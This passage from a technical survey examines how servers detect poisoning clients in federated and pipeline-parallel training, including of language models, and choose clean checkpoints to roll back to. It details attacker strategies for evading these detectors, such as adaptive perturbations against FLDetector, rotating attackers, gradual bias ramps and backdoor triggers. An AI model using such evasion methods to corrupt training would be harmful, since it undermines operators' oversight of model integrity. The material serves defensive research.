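Together, these totals limit the harm a participant can do. Let the error eᵢ(s) be the difference between participant i's update and the true gradient, and let w* be the best model. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, the harm that participant i does depends on the sum of ⟨eᵢ(s), w(s) − w*⟩ over the run. The server does not know w*, but w(s) − w* equals (w(s) − w(1)) + (w(1) − w*), so the sum splits into the error in Aᵢ and the inner product of the error in Bᵢ with the fixed vector w(1) − w*. If both totals stay close to their correct values, the participant cannot have done much harm.

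The server estimates the correct totals with medians and permanently removes anyone who strays too far from them. It also removes anyone who sends a single update more than 4V from the median update, where V is the largest error an honest update can have. The threshold for B is

4V · √(T · ln(16nT/p))

where T is the planned number of rounds, n the number of participants and p the accepted chance of failure. Alistarh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the server never removes an honest participant. Some attackers may survive to the end, but the extra loss they cause shrinks in proportion to (f/n)/√T, ignoring logarithms, where f is the number of attackers. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better.

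Protecting honest participants this strictly makes detection slow. For 100 participants, 2,000 rounds and p = 0.05, the threshold is about 758V. An attacker who shifts every update by V/2 needs roughly 1,500 rounds to reach it, so one who starts in round 801 is still participating when training ends. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, identically distributed data and a fixed honest majority.

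*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to losses like those of neural networks. Its algorithm, SafeguardSGD, tracks each participant's total over a shorter and a longer window and resets the total to zero when a window ends. The reset removes the honest history that would otherwise hide a participant who starts attacking late. In the example, a total reset after round 800 would expose a typical attacker in 256 rounds instead of 600. A window much shorter than 256 rounds would usually miss the attacker.

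In a test on an image classifier with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, SafeguardSGD found all four under the small-bias attack of Baruch and colleagues. It kept accuracy at about 92 per cent, the same as training on honest workers alone, while accuracy under the other defences fell below 35 per cent. In another test, the attackers behaved honestly for the first half of a pass through the data. The deviation in their totals grew at the ordinary √t rate until they began attacking, then grew linearly, so SafeguardSGD detected them quickly.

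SafeguardSGD found none of the attackers when they reversed their gradients and shrank them to 60 per cent of their size. Accuracy fell only to 89.3 per cent, which fits the theory that undetected attackers do limited harm. But on a harder dataset with 100 classes, the same attack left accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 68 per cent under attacks that SafeguardSGD could handle. Setting the thresholds also required a trial run on an honest worker, and a federated server has no client known to be honest.

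### Comparing a client with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a test that compares each client with its own earlier updates. The server predicts the client's next update from its last one and the model's latest movement:

predicted gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

H is an estimate of how gradients change as the model's parameters change. The server averages each client's prediction error over the last 10 rounds. If the averages fall into clearly separate groups, the server flags the clients in the group with the larger errors.

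The one-parameter losses from the previous section show why this can work on varied data. A client with loss ½(θ − c)² has the gradient θ − c. When the model moves from θ = 10 to θ = 9.5, the gradient falls by 0.5 whatever c is, so the prediction is exact even for a client with an unusual c. An attacker who reverses its gradient sends −(10 − c) and then −(9.5 − c). The server predicts a fall of 0.5, but the update rises by 0.5, so the error is 1.

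In the same example, FLDetector would miss an attacker who computes its updates as if c were 5, like the two who dragged the model to θ = 4 in the previous section, because those updates are consistent and produce no prediction error. In real networks, honest clients produce some error because their losses curve differently and, as Cao and colleagues point out, FLDetector uses the same H for everyone.

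The theorem in *FLDetector* covers only identically distributed data, plain FedAvg and one type of attack. In an experiment where the attack began in round 50, the server detected it at about round 60. A 10-round memory makes detection fast when the attack is strong, but it also discards evidence quickly, and the attackers' scores fell back when they paused. After removing the flagged clients, the server restarts training, so it doesn't need to date the attack but loses all the progress made so far.

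An attacker who knows the method can work around it. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) had malicious clients calculate the server's prediction, add a harmful change about as large as a typical prediction error, and send the result. Some attackers escaped detection in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset, training method and proportion of attackers, and the server wrongly removed many honest clients.

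### Honest clients who look like attackers

A false negative is a malicious client that the server fails to flag, and a false positive is an honest client that it flags. In the hypothetical run, a false negative rate of 10 per cent leaves 2 of the 20 attackers in training, and a false positive rate of 10 per cent excludes 8 of the 80 honest clients.

A server can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose the operator responds to the alarm by checking every client's total once, after round 1,400. With a bias of 0.25 and identically distributed data, the average results are as follows.

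| Threshold | Attackers found, of 20 | Honest clients flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 4√t | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 3√t | 16.9 | 0.2 |
| 2.5√t | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| 2√t | 19.6 | 3.6 |

When the alarm goes off, about half the attackers are still below the strict threshold suitable for continuous monitoring, so the list of clients who triggered the alarm does not include all the culprits.

Heterogeneity makes the choice much harder. If an honest hospital's patients shift its updates by 0.25 from the average, its total drifts exactly as an attacker's does. More rounds strengthen the evidence that the hospital is different, but provide no information about why.

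Khan and colleagues measured how the choice of dataset affects FLDetector. It found every attacker and flagged no honest client on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, even after they slightly perturbed the data. But it missed every attacker on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset that differs naturally from client to client. This affects how to interpret published detection rates, because about 30 per cent of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only MNIST.

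False positives can also exclude useful data. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) points out that an honest client with some poor-quality data may look malicious but hold the only examples of a rare class. Its method compares short and long gradient histories to separate such clients from attackers, so the server can still use their data. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when attackers combine targeted and untargeted attacks. The paper proposes that the server generate its own dataset and use it to detect malicious clients.

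### Attackers who take turns

The hypothetical attackers could take turns, with four of the 20 active at a time. Each would then add an average bias of only 0.05 per round, so no attacker's total would cross the 4√t line within 2,000 rounds, but the attack would be weaker. The proof by Alistarh and colleagues still covers this case, because the same 20 clients are responsible throughout and their totals limit the harm they do.

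The proof fails if the attacker can keep moving to new clients. After enough moves, every client has sent some bad updates, and no fixed honest majority remains. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly address this by readmitting everyone at the end of each long window and restarting detection. In their experiments this preserved good accuracy under the small-bias attack, and their theory allows good and bad workers to swap identities at each reset. Resetting also lets a machine return after a temporary fault, but known attackers return too and must be caught again.

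*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents DynaBRO, a method that uses multi-level Monte Carlo estimation to avoid relying on a participant's history. Participants compute gradients on small batches in most rounds and on much larger ones in a few randomly chosen rounds. The server combines robust aggregates from different batch sizes into one estimate. Much of the noise cancels within a single round, so the server does not need the same participants to remain honest for hundreds of rounds.

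DynaBRO tolerates changes in which clients are malicious, as long as the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. With at most about √T changes, it converges almost as fast as the best methods for fixed attackers. For 2,000 rounds, √T is about 45, so an attacker who moved to new clients every 50 rounds, making about 40 changes, would be roughly within this range, ignoring constants, but one who moved every round would not. The result is about convergence and doesn't identify the culprits or when the contamination began.

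### SENTINEL and models split across workers

The methods above assume that each participant computes an update for the whole model. Large language models are often too big for one volunteer's machine, so open training runs may use pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Workers pass intermediate results (activations) forward to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. A corrupted message can spread through later stages and make honest workers there look guilty.

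*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the messages at its stage and uses four distance measures to compare every new message with it. It flags a message whose distance is unusual compared with the last 100 steps, and adjusts its thresholds to keep the false alarm rate low, for example below 1 per cent. When it flags a worker, it signals later verifiers not to count the damaged batch against their own workers. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme deviation, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. A worker that misbehaved once every 101 steps would never reach five violations, although the verifier could still flag each bad message.

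The main tests used a model with 600 million parameters, split into 16 stages with eight workers each. In the hardest mixed test, three of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and each used an attack chosen at random from several.

| Training text | Attackers banned | Share of bans that were correct | Average steps before a ban | Final loss | Loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
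| C4 | 92.3% | 83.7% | 78 | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| FineWeb | 92.3% | 81.8% | 66 | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| OpenWebText | 87.2% | 91.9% | 53 | 3.784 | 3.778 |

The percentages for C4 are consistent with bans on 36 of the 39 attackers and 7 honest workers. The final losses show little damage to the model. The moving average was essential to this result. In a separate test, comparing messages only with the current average mostly banned honest workers and led to a loss of 6.2.

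With a quarter of the workers malicious, SENTINEL caught none of those who reversed their gradients or flipped some of the signs at random. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with a fixed threshold, that undetected attackers cannot keep training more than a certain distance from a good solution. They describe the practical effect as limited, but the worst of these attacks raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which means the model gave the correct next token about 16 per cent less probability on average. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL banned every worker who sent activations from 100 steps earlier, but it also banned five honest workers for every three attackers.

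SENTINEL also requires the verifiers and the workers in the first and last stages to be honest, and everyone to be honest during a warm-up of 1,000 steps. Every stage must have an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment achieves this if there are few enough attackers, but for 16 stages of eight workers and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives a limit of zero attackers. If 37.5 per cent of all workers were attackers, random assignment would give each stage about a one in three chance of having at least four, and so no honest majority. The method does not address backdoors, or dishonesty when workers in the same stage average their parameter gradients.

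If everyone was honest during the 1,000-step warm-up, a checkpoint from the end of it is clean by assumption, and any contamination must have come later. A federated run that accepts unknown clients from the first round has no such checkpoint.

### Tracing back from the damage

An operator who has found an input that the finished model misclassifies can use it to look for the clients responsible. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) presents FLForensics, in which the server uses stored checkpoints and updates to estimate how much each client pushed the model towards that wrong answer.

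An honest client with many examples of the wrongly predicted class may push the model in the same direction as a malicious one. In tests on small colour images, a version of FLForensics that relied only on the misclassified input flagged more than 10 per cent of honest clients, or at least eight people's devices. The full method flagged none in those tests, and its overall accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every experiment. FLDetector often failed on the same kind of varied data. But FLForensics works only if someone notices the misclassified input and recognises it as part of an attack, which may never happen if the trigger is rarely used.

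*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) has the server maintain several models, compare their parameters and test them on its own prompts. The server raises an alarm when the models diverge abnormally. An alarm may show that something went wrong in a particular round, but the server must still identify the client responsible.

The paper also shows that client histories are hard to use when clients come and go. To run an older history-based detector for comparison, it filled each missing round with the client's most recent update, which adds no new evidence. Khan and colleagues judge FLDetector unsuitable for federations of many phones because of this shortage of history.

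### What the operator can say about round 801

Dating the attack requires old updates as well as recent ones. An operator who kept only the 10 rounds of updates that FLDetector uses may identify clients who were misbehaving around round 1,400, but can't tell when they began. Keeping every update takes a lot of storage. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes for a 1,000-round run on MNIST, a small task.

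If the operator did keep everything, it can look for the point where a suspect's total changed from random wandering to steady drift. With a bias of 0.25, the drift over k rounds is 0.25k and the noise is about √k, so the drift takes 64 rounds to reach twice the noise. A single attacker's record therefore leaves the date uncertain by at least several dozen rounds, which is enough to confuse two neighbouring checkpoints. If all 20 attackers began together, the operator could combine their records and date the change to within a few rounds of round 801.

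Knowing the date also helps to find the culprits. Summing only rounds 801 to 1,400 removes the noise from the honest period, so even with the strict four-deviation threshold the operator finds about 19 or 20 of the attackers, compared with 10 when summing over the whole run. In practice the operator has to look for the date and the culprits at the same time, and mistakes in one affect the other.

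This good result depends on the attack starting abruptly. The attackers could instead increase their bias steadily, starting from zero in round 801 and reaching the same total drift by round 1,400. Over the first 100 rounds, even their combined drift would be less than twice the noise. The checkpoint from round 900 would look clean although it already contained corrupted updates.

Missing an attacker is more serious, because the clean period ends with the first bad update from anyone. If the operator identifies 18 of the 20 attackers and dates them all to round 801, one of the two it missed may have started in round 300. Heterogeneity can cause the opposite mistake. An honest client whose data changed in round 500 may appear to have begun an attack then, and the operator would roll back further than necessary.

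If its assumptions about honest data hold, the operator can therefore conclude that the clients it identified were sending biased updates soon after round 800. Some clients may have been dishonest before then, and unlike a data-centre operator, it cannot replay the earlier rounds to check.

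## Choosing the checkpoint

Once the operator has a list of suspects and an approximate date, it can choose a checkpoint to return to. Any checkpoint saved after the first bad update is contaminated, and returning to one saved long before that update discards good work. In the hypothetical run, where the attack starts in round 801, the best choice is round 800. From there the operator has 1,200 rounds left to run, compared with 1,100 from round 900 and 700 from round 1,300.

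Returning to a checkpoint that is too late can waste much more training than returning to one that is too early. Returning to round 700 instead of 800 adds 100 rounds. Returning to round 900 saves 100 rounds, but if the contamination survives retraining, the operator has to go back to round 800 and run another 1,200. On average, choosing round 900 saves training only if the chance of this is below 1 in 12. That threshold applies only if the operator would notice the surviving contamination, which it may not if the attackers planted a backdoor.

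### How many checkpoints to keep

The operator can return to round 800 only if it still has that checkpoint, and storage is limited. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied this problem for long scientific computations, where errors may also come to light late. Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints and μ the average time between errors. Saving takes up a share C/T of the run. Each error costs T/2 of lost work on average, plus the delay before detection and the time to restart. The share of time wasted is therefore roughly

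C/T + T/(2μ) + (detection delay + restart time)/μ

The last term does not depend on T, so the best spacing is about √(2Cμ), no matter how slow detection is. For a machine that has an error every 8.76 hours and takes 10 minutes to save a checkpoint, this gives about 100 minutes.

Slow detection does affect how many checkpoints the operator must keep. Aupy and colleagues calculated the risk for a 10-day job on this machine that keeps only its last three checkpoints, with an average detection delay of about 18 minutes. The chance that an error is detected only after the last clean checkpoint has been deleted is 1 in 2,617. If saving and restarting become ten times faster, the formula gives an interval of about half an hour between checkpoints. The three checkpoints then cover a much shorter period, and the risk rises to about one half. Spacing them 6,650 seconds apart lowers the risk to 1 in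 10,000 but raises the wasted share of the run from 9.55 to 15 per cent.

Fast checkpointing is now practical for large language models. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a method that lowers training efficiency by only 0.71 per cent. Operators who use such methods to save more often also need to keep more copies, or keep some for longer.

In the hypothetical run, the latest six checkpoints are all contaminated, so an operator that keeps only the most recent checkpoints needs seven of them. With only six slots, it could keep rounds 200, 600, 1,000, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400. It would then return to round 600 and repeat 200 good rounds instead of starting over. Aupy and colleagues suggest studying schemes like this, which keep some older checkpoints instead of only the most recent ones.

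### Why a checksum is not enough

A checksum is a short number computed from every byte of a file. The operator records it when saving a checkpoint and computes it again when loading. If the two numbers match, the file has almost certainly not changed in storage. But the checksum will also match if the model was already contaminated when it was saved, so all 14 checkpoints in the hypothetical run would pass.

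The operator needs a test of the model itself. Aupy and colleagues also analysed runs with such a test, assuming it always detects an error. If the state passes the test just before the operator saves it, that checkpoint is certain to be correct. When tests are slow, the operator can save several checkpoints per test and examine the untested ones only after something goes wrong. In one of their examples, where saving a checkpoint took 60 seconds and running a test took 300, testing before every second checkpoint wasted the least time.

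With a reliable test, the operator could also find the last clean checkpoint quickly. If contamination never disappears by itself, the operator can repeatedly test the middle checkpoint of those remaining and rule out half of them. In the hypothetical run this takes at most four tests, compared with seven when stepping back one checkpoint at a time from round 1,400.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) tests whether a federated model has become worse. Clients measure the current model's loss on their own data, and the server averages the results. If the average is more than γ times the previous one, the server discards the model and returns to the last approved checkpoint. This can undo a sudden, crude attack within a round. But with γ = 1.05, attackers could raise the loss by 4 per cent a round and double it in 18 rounds without triggering a rollback. A backdoor would also pass the test,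 and malicious clients can report false losses.

### Testing the machines with SCOUT

Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model, each on its own set of GPUs and working on different data. A data centre can use this redundancy to build a better test. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that compares GPUs holding the same part of the model in different copies. If four copies are each split across two GPUs, for example, there are two groups of four equivalent GPUs. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 128 GPUs in each group.

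Equivalent GPUs normally produce different results because their data differ. SCOUT removes this difference in a short test between training steps:

1. One GPU sends its peers the input for a selected layer of the model, along with the state of its random number generator.
2. Every GPU in the group repeats the same calculation on a copy, so the test does not affect training.
3. Each reduces its result to a 64-bit signature, and the group exchanges signatures.
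4. If more than half the signatures agree, SCOUT reports any GPU with a different one as faulty.

The test input need not be correct, as long as every GPU uses the same one. With two GPUs, SCOUT can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty GPU. Wang estimates that testing one layer of a 50-layer model every 20 steps, with three versions of the input, takes 0.3 per cent of training time.

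SCOUT infers that a saved model is clean if its test finds no faulty GPU. The test does not directly show that the model's parameters are correct. If a faulty GPU sends a wrong gradient during training, the system averages it into every copy of the model, and healthy GPUs will then get the same results from any calculation that uses those wrong parameters. The inference therefore works only if a GPU that made an error during training is likely to make another during a test.

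SCOUT certifies a checkpoint after one passed test if the model's calculations always have the same shape. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to test because they send each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The number of pieces each subnetwork receives keeps changing, and some faults appear only at certain sizes. SCOUT therefore prepares K tests that together cover the expected sizes and runs them in rotation. In one profiling experiment, 16 tests covered 3,457 sizes.

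One full rotation of tests is not enough to certify a checkpoint. Suppose there are four tests, A, B, C and D, and a GPU develops a fault that only A can detect, just after passing A. The GPU then passes B, C and D while sending bad gradients during training, so the checkpoint saved at the end of the rotation is contaminated even though the GPU passed all four tests. SCOUT therefore treats this checkpoint only as a candidate and runs all four tests again. If the fault persists, A detects it and the system returns to an older verified checkpoint. With K tests per rotation, a candidate becomes verified only after 2K clean tests, one full rotation before the save and one after it.

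The extra rotation means rolling back further. With 16 tests and one test every 20 steps, a rotation takes 320 steps, so the newest verified checkpoint is between 320 and 640 steps old. SCOUT rolls back to this checkpoint after a confirmed silent error or when it cannot reach one of the machines. After most other failures, it first runs every test and, if they all pass, uses the latest checkpoint instead.

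Wang tested SCOUT by injecting faults through software on up to 16 GPUs in two machines. In three arrangements of the model across the GPUs, SCOUT identified the corrupted GPU, rejected the contaminated checkpoint and restored the preceding state exactly. It also traced all 344 numerical errors injected in a broader set of tests, including 64 that were nearly invisible, and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. In a smaller test with K = 2, SCOUT saved a candidate at step 2 and verified it at step 4. After Wang injected a fault at step 5, SCOUT returned to step 2.

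These results show that the mechanism works for the injected faults, but real hardware may fail in other ways. A fault that occurs only once can contaminate a checkpoint that SCOUT later verifies. If every GPU in a group has the same fault, their outputs match and the fault goes undetected. Wang did not measure how far real runs would roll back or how much the tests slow them down.

SCOUT assumes that faulty GPUs are a minority and that each GPU sends the same answer to all its peers. It is not a Byzantine agreement protocol, which would have to work even when some participants lie. A malicious participant could pass every test and send corrupted gradients only during training. A federated server can't rule this out, whereas a data-centre operator usually can because it controls the machines.

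Other data-centre systems are designed to detect corruption sooner, so that rollbacks are shorter. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes AEGIS, a system developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses a low-overhead sensor to flag possible corruption and a separate verifier to confirm it.

### Scoring federated checkpoints with Crab

A federated server can't repeat its clients' work, but it can estimate how much attackers influenced each saved model once it has identified them. Jiang, Shen and colleagues use this idea in Crab, the method they present in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). Crab accepts a checkpoint that the attackers have affected only a little, rather than requiring a clean one.

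Crab first reduces the history that the server has to store. The server divides training into windows, each ending when the loss has fallen by 10 per cent. In each window it keeps the 60 per cent of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. From each of those rounds it keeps the 70 per cent of client updates closest in direction to the aggregate. It therefore stores 42 per cent of all updates.

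When the server learns who the attackers are, it goes through the stored rounds. In round i, the influence of a group of clients is

Iᵢ = (average update of the group) − (aggregate from the previous stored round)

where clients with more data count for more. The sensitivity score of stored model j adds up how much the influence changes in each round when the server leaves out the detected clients:

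S(j) = Σ_{i≤j} ‖Iᵢ(all stored clients) − Iᵢ(stored clients not detected)‖

The server returns to the latest model for which

S(j) ≤ β · Σ_{i≤j} ‖Iᵢ(stored clients not detected)‖

The threshold β sets how much influence from the attackers the operator will accept, as a fraction of the influence of the remaining clients. (Jiang and colleagues print the right-hand side without the length bars, but without them it is a vector and cannot be compared with S.)

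Selective storage can keep an attack from showing up in this score. Suppose seven honest clients send (1, 0) and three attackers send (0, 0.9), where the second number concerns a parameter that only the attackers' trigger uses. The average is (0.7, 0.27). The honest updates are closer to it in direction (cosine similarity 0.93, against 0.36 for the attackers' updates), so the server stores only the seven honest updates, and the attackers' sensitivity score for the round is zero. Jiang and colleagues interpret a zero score as a sign that the clients had little effect on the model. But in the earlier two-parameter model, with a learning rate of 0.1, this round alone would let the trigger z = 1,000 move the prediction by 27, more than five times the amount that counts as bad behaviour.

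After choosing the checkpoint, the server retrains with the remaining clients. They compute new updates, and the server keeps each update's direction but rescales its length to match that client's stored update. This continues until the server has used all the stored rounds. Like Crab, the earlier methods FedEraser and FedRecover use stored updates, but they start again from the initial model.

Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 clients and 40 rounds on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They made 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the clients malicious and assumed that the server had identified all of them. In the hardest backdoor test on MNIST, with half the clients malicious, the attacked model was 46.69 per cent accurate. Crab raised this to 88.11 per cent, compared with 93.28 per cent for retraining from scratch. After recovery from the same attack, accuracy was 78.97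 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 46.61 per cent on CIFAR-10.

The attack success rate fell to around 10 per cent. The attackers' chosen output was class 0, and about a tenth of the test images belong to that class, so a model without a backdoor would give roughly the same rate. In these tests, some contamination in the starting checkpoint did little lasting harm.

Most of Crab's saving came from storing only 60 per cent of the rounds and repeating only those, rather than from the choice of checkpoint. Crab typically returned to a model from between rounds 5 and 7 when few clients were malicious, and to one from round 2 or 3 when half were. The rollback therefore saved at most seven of the 40 rounds.

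Raising the threshold β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.33 to 80.48 per cent, and Jiang and colleagues used 0.3 for their main experiments. At 0.9 accuracy fluctuated and clearly declined, which they attribute to a backdoor already present in the checkpoint. An operator cannot safely choose β by accuracy alone, because a backdoor may leave accuracy unchanged.

### What Crab's certificate measures

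Jiang and colleagues call Crab "certified" because of a theorem that limits the distance between the recovered model and one "trained from scratch". In the appendix, both runs start from the same rollback checkpoint, not from a fresh initial model, so despite the wording this is not claim (2) from the first section.

Call the rollback checkpoint w₀, the recovered model after r rounds v_r, and the comparison model after τ rounds w_τ. The proof begins with the triangle inequality:

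‖v_r − w_τ‖ ≤ ‖v_r − w₀‖ + ‖w_τ − w₀‖

It then limits how far each run can travel from w₀ and adds the two distances. The theorem gives the result as

‖v_r − w_τ‖ ≤ √(η[D(r + τ) + (M/2)η²u²(r·s + τ)])

Here η is the learning rate, D is the gap between the loss at w₀ and the lowest possible loss, and M is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes. u is the maximum length of a client update, and s is a sum of squared scaling factors from Crab's recovery rounds.

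The last step of the proof contains an error. It bounds the two distances by √a and √b, then replaces the sum of these bounds with √(a + b). If a = 9 and b = 16, the sum is 7, but √(a + b) is only 5. In general, the sum is at most √(2(a + b)), so the printed bound needs an extra factor of √2. The final τ should also be τ², as it is in the preceding calculation.

An earlier step of the proof has a more serious problem, because it substitutes the true gradient of the loss for the noisy updates the server actually applies. The distance a run travels depends on those updates, which can still move the model near a good solution, where the true gradient can be almost zero.

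A simpler argument gives a valid bound. If no update is longer than u, the comparison run moves at most ηu per round, and so does Crab, because it rescales its updates to the lengths of stored ones. The two models then end at most ηu(r + τ) apart. With 40 original rounds, 24 of them stored, and a rollback to the fourth stored round, Crab runs 20 rounds and the theorem compares it with 40 rounds of ordinary training, so the bound is 60ηu.

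This argument doesn't depend on the remaining clients being honest, and would hold even if they all sent malicious updates of length u or less. The bound is zero before recovery starts, when both models are still the rollback checkpoint, and grows with every round of recovery.

The bound does not depend on contamination in that checkpoint. In the earlier example of an attack on Krum, 100 malicious rounds moved the two-parameter model from (1, 0) to (1, 9). Honest training leaves the second parameter unchanged, so if both runs start from (1, 9), both end there. The distance between the final models is zero, but the trigger still moves the prediction by 9,000. A model retrained from a fresh start would end at (1, 0). Crab's theorem therefore does not prove that the recovered model is close to one retrained from scratch, nor does it certify unlearning, although the paper's experiments are still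 evidence that the method can work.

These criticisms concern the 2024 text. The later journal version, *Toward Efficient and Certified Recovery From Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), still claims a bounded difference from training from scratch, according to the abstract on the author's page.

### A bound that includes the checkpoint

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, choose a checkpoint in a similar way but compare it with the right model. They ask how far the saved model is from the one that the same number of rounds would have produced without the removed client. In each round s, the server measures Δ(s), the change in the aggregate when it leaves that client out. The score after n rounds is

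Ψ(n) = Σ_{s<n} q^(local training steps since round s) · Δ(s)

The factor q accounts for how an early change affects later training. It is 1 for convex losses and 1 + ηM for general smooth losses, such as those of some neural networks. The server returns to the latest model whose score is within a chosen budget, then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. These two steps are meant to give the (ε, δ) guarantee in claim (3).

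The proof does not require the removed client to have been honest, because the server measures what that client actually sent. It does assume that the remaining clients honestly take ordinary gradient steps on their own data in both the real and the imagined run.

For neural networks, the factor q can make the bound useless. With a learning rate of 0.01, M = 1 and five local steps per round, the bound multiplies a change made 100 rounds ago by about 145. Fraboni and colleagues set q to 1 in their experiments, including those with neural networks. The measured distance stayed below the resulting score in every case they tried, but this does not prove that it always will. On average, the method was 52 per cent faster than retraining from scratch.

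The guarantee in those experiments was also weak. They used ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so a defect could be thousands of times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The noise formula comes from a theorem that covers only ε below 1. For a client that uses up the whole budget, direct calculation with ε = 10 gives a δ of about 0.04 instead of 0.01.

Groups of attackers are also difficult to handle, because when the server removes several clients, SIFU uses only the largest of their individual scores, and its theorem covers each client separately. If 20 of 100 clients all add the same bias to their updates, removing all 20 changes the average about 25 times as much as removing one. A checkpoint may therefore be within the budget for every attacker but far outside it for the group.

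SIFU also counts all of a client's contributions, harmful or not. In the hypothetical run, the honest updates the attackers sent for 800 rounds use up the budget too. The operator may therefore have to return to a much earlier round than 800 to certify that it has removed the clients, even though round 800 contains no trace of the attack.

### Scoring rounds 800, 900 and 1,300

The table gives the typical ratio of Crab's sensitivity score to the influence of the remaining clients in the hypothetical run. Crab accepts a checkpoint if this ratio is at most β. As in the previous section, honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every parameter, and the attackers add a fixed bias from round 801. We also assume that the true gradient changes little between rounds, all clients have equal amounts of data, and the server has stored every update and identified all 20 attackers.

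| Checkpoint | Rounds of attack included | Rounds left to run | Ratio, bias 0.25 | Ratio, bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 1,200 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 900 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.347 | 0.418 |
| 1,300 | 500 | 700 | 0.379 | 0.584 |

The clean checkpoint has a ratio of a third because leaving out any 20 clients changes the average, even if they are honest. With β = 0.3, the value Jiang and colleagues used, the server would reject all three checkpoints and go back to the beginning or close to it. With a bias of 0.25, β = 0.34 selects round 800, β = 0.35 selects round 900, and β = 0.4 accepts even round 1,400. An operator could not set β so precisely without already knowing when the attack began. The stronger attack requires less precision, because any β from 0.34 to 0.41 would select round 800.

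The score works poorly for the weak attack because it adds up the lengths of each round's changes, so random changes accumulate in proportion to the number of rounds. If the server added the changes first and then took the length, much of the noise would cancel, as it does in the running totals used for detection. With a bias of 0.25, the typical result per parameter would then be 1.4 at round 800, 5.2 at round 900 and 25 at round 1,300.

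This alternative only estimates the attackers' direct push, and it works best if they always push in the same direction. If they increased their bias gradually from zero, as in the earlier variation, the figure at round 900 would be 1.7, compared with 1.5 from noise alone. The operator would need to know the noise level accurately to notice the difference. Returning to round 700 or 800 would be safer, but would mean repeating one or two hundred more rounds than starting from round 900.

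## Retraining from the checkpoint

After loading the checkpoint, the server resumes training with the clients it still trusts. If the operator of the hypothetical run returns to round 800 and has excluded all 20 attackers, the remaining training is clean. But the operator usually knows only roughly when the attack began, and may load a model that was already trained on some corrupted rounds. Whether honest training then removes the contamination depends mostly on the shape of the loss.

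### What the starting model does in a convergence proof

The bound in the convergence theorem for robust aggregation depends on the starting model only through D, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Apart from the error floor, the bound on the average squared gradient is proportional to MD/T, where M limits how fast the gradient changes and T is the number of rounds. A checkpoint with twice the gap needs twice as many rounds to reach the same bound.

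The theorem holds from any starting point, including a contaminated one, but it guarantees only that the average gradient is small. A backdoored model can meet this condition from the first round, as the two-parameter model does at (1, 9), where the attack on Krum left it.

Strongly convex losses behave much better. Such a loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ > 0 in every direction, so it has a single lowest point w*. Gradient descent with a learning rate η of at most 1/M then gives

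‖w(t) − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)^t · ‖w(0) − w*‖

Two runs that start from different models also approach each other at this rate, so the effect of the starting model shrinks geometrically. With ημ = 0.01, the 1,200 rounds after round 800 shrink any initial difference by a factor of about 170,000. With ημ = 0.001, the factor is only 3.3.

Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, makes the two-parameter example strongly convex. If the learning rate and decay strength are both 0.1, each round shrinks b by 1 per cent, and after about 750 rounds the trigger z = 1,000 moves the prediction by less than 5. But the decay also moves a from 1 to about 0.91, which makes the model worse for honest clients. A decay strength of 0.01 does less harm but takes about 7,500 rounds to disable the trigger.

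Ordinary convexity is not enough to ensure that retraining removes the starting model's influence. Fraboni and colleagues show this with a linear regression that has more features than examples. Gradient descent never changes the parameters in directions the examples do not cover, so whatever the starting model contained in those directions remains. The parameter b in the two-parameter model is one of these directions.

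The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is sometimes used to describe large neural networks near their initial parameters. It requires

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ · (L(θ) − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent then brings the loss down to L* geometrically from any start, even if the loss is not convex. But many different models may have this lowest loss. The two-parameter example satisfies the condition with μ = 1 for every value of b, so a perfect honest loss does not show that training has removed the backdoor.

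Without any such condition, a small contamination can grow during retraining. The one-parameter loss ¼(w² − 1)² has minima at w = −1 and w = 1. Gradient descent from a clean checkpoint at 0.01 ends at 1. If attackers moved the checkpoint to −0.01, the same honest training ends at −1. Both final models have zero gradient and the lowest possible loss, but they are 2 apart, while the checkpoints were only 0.02 apart.

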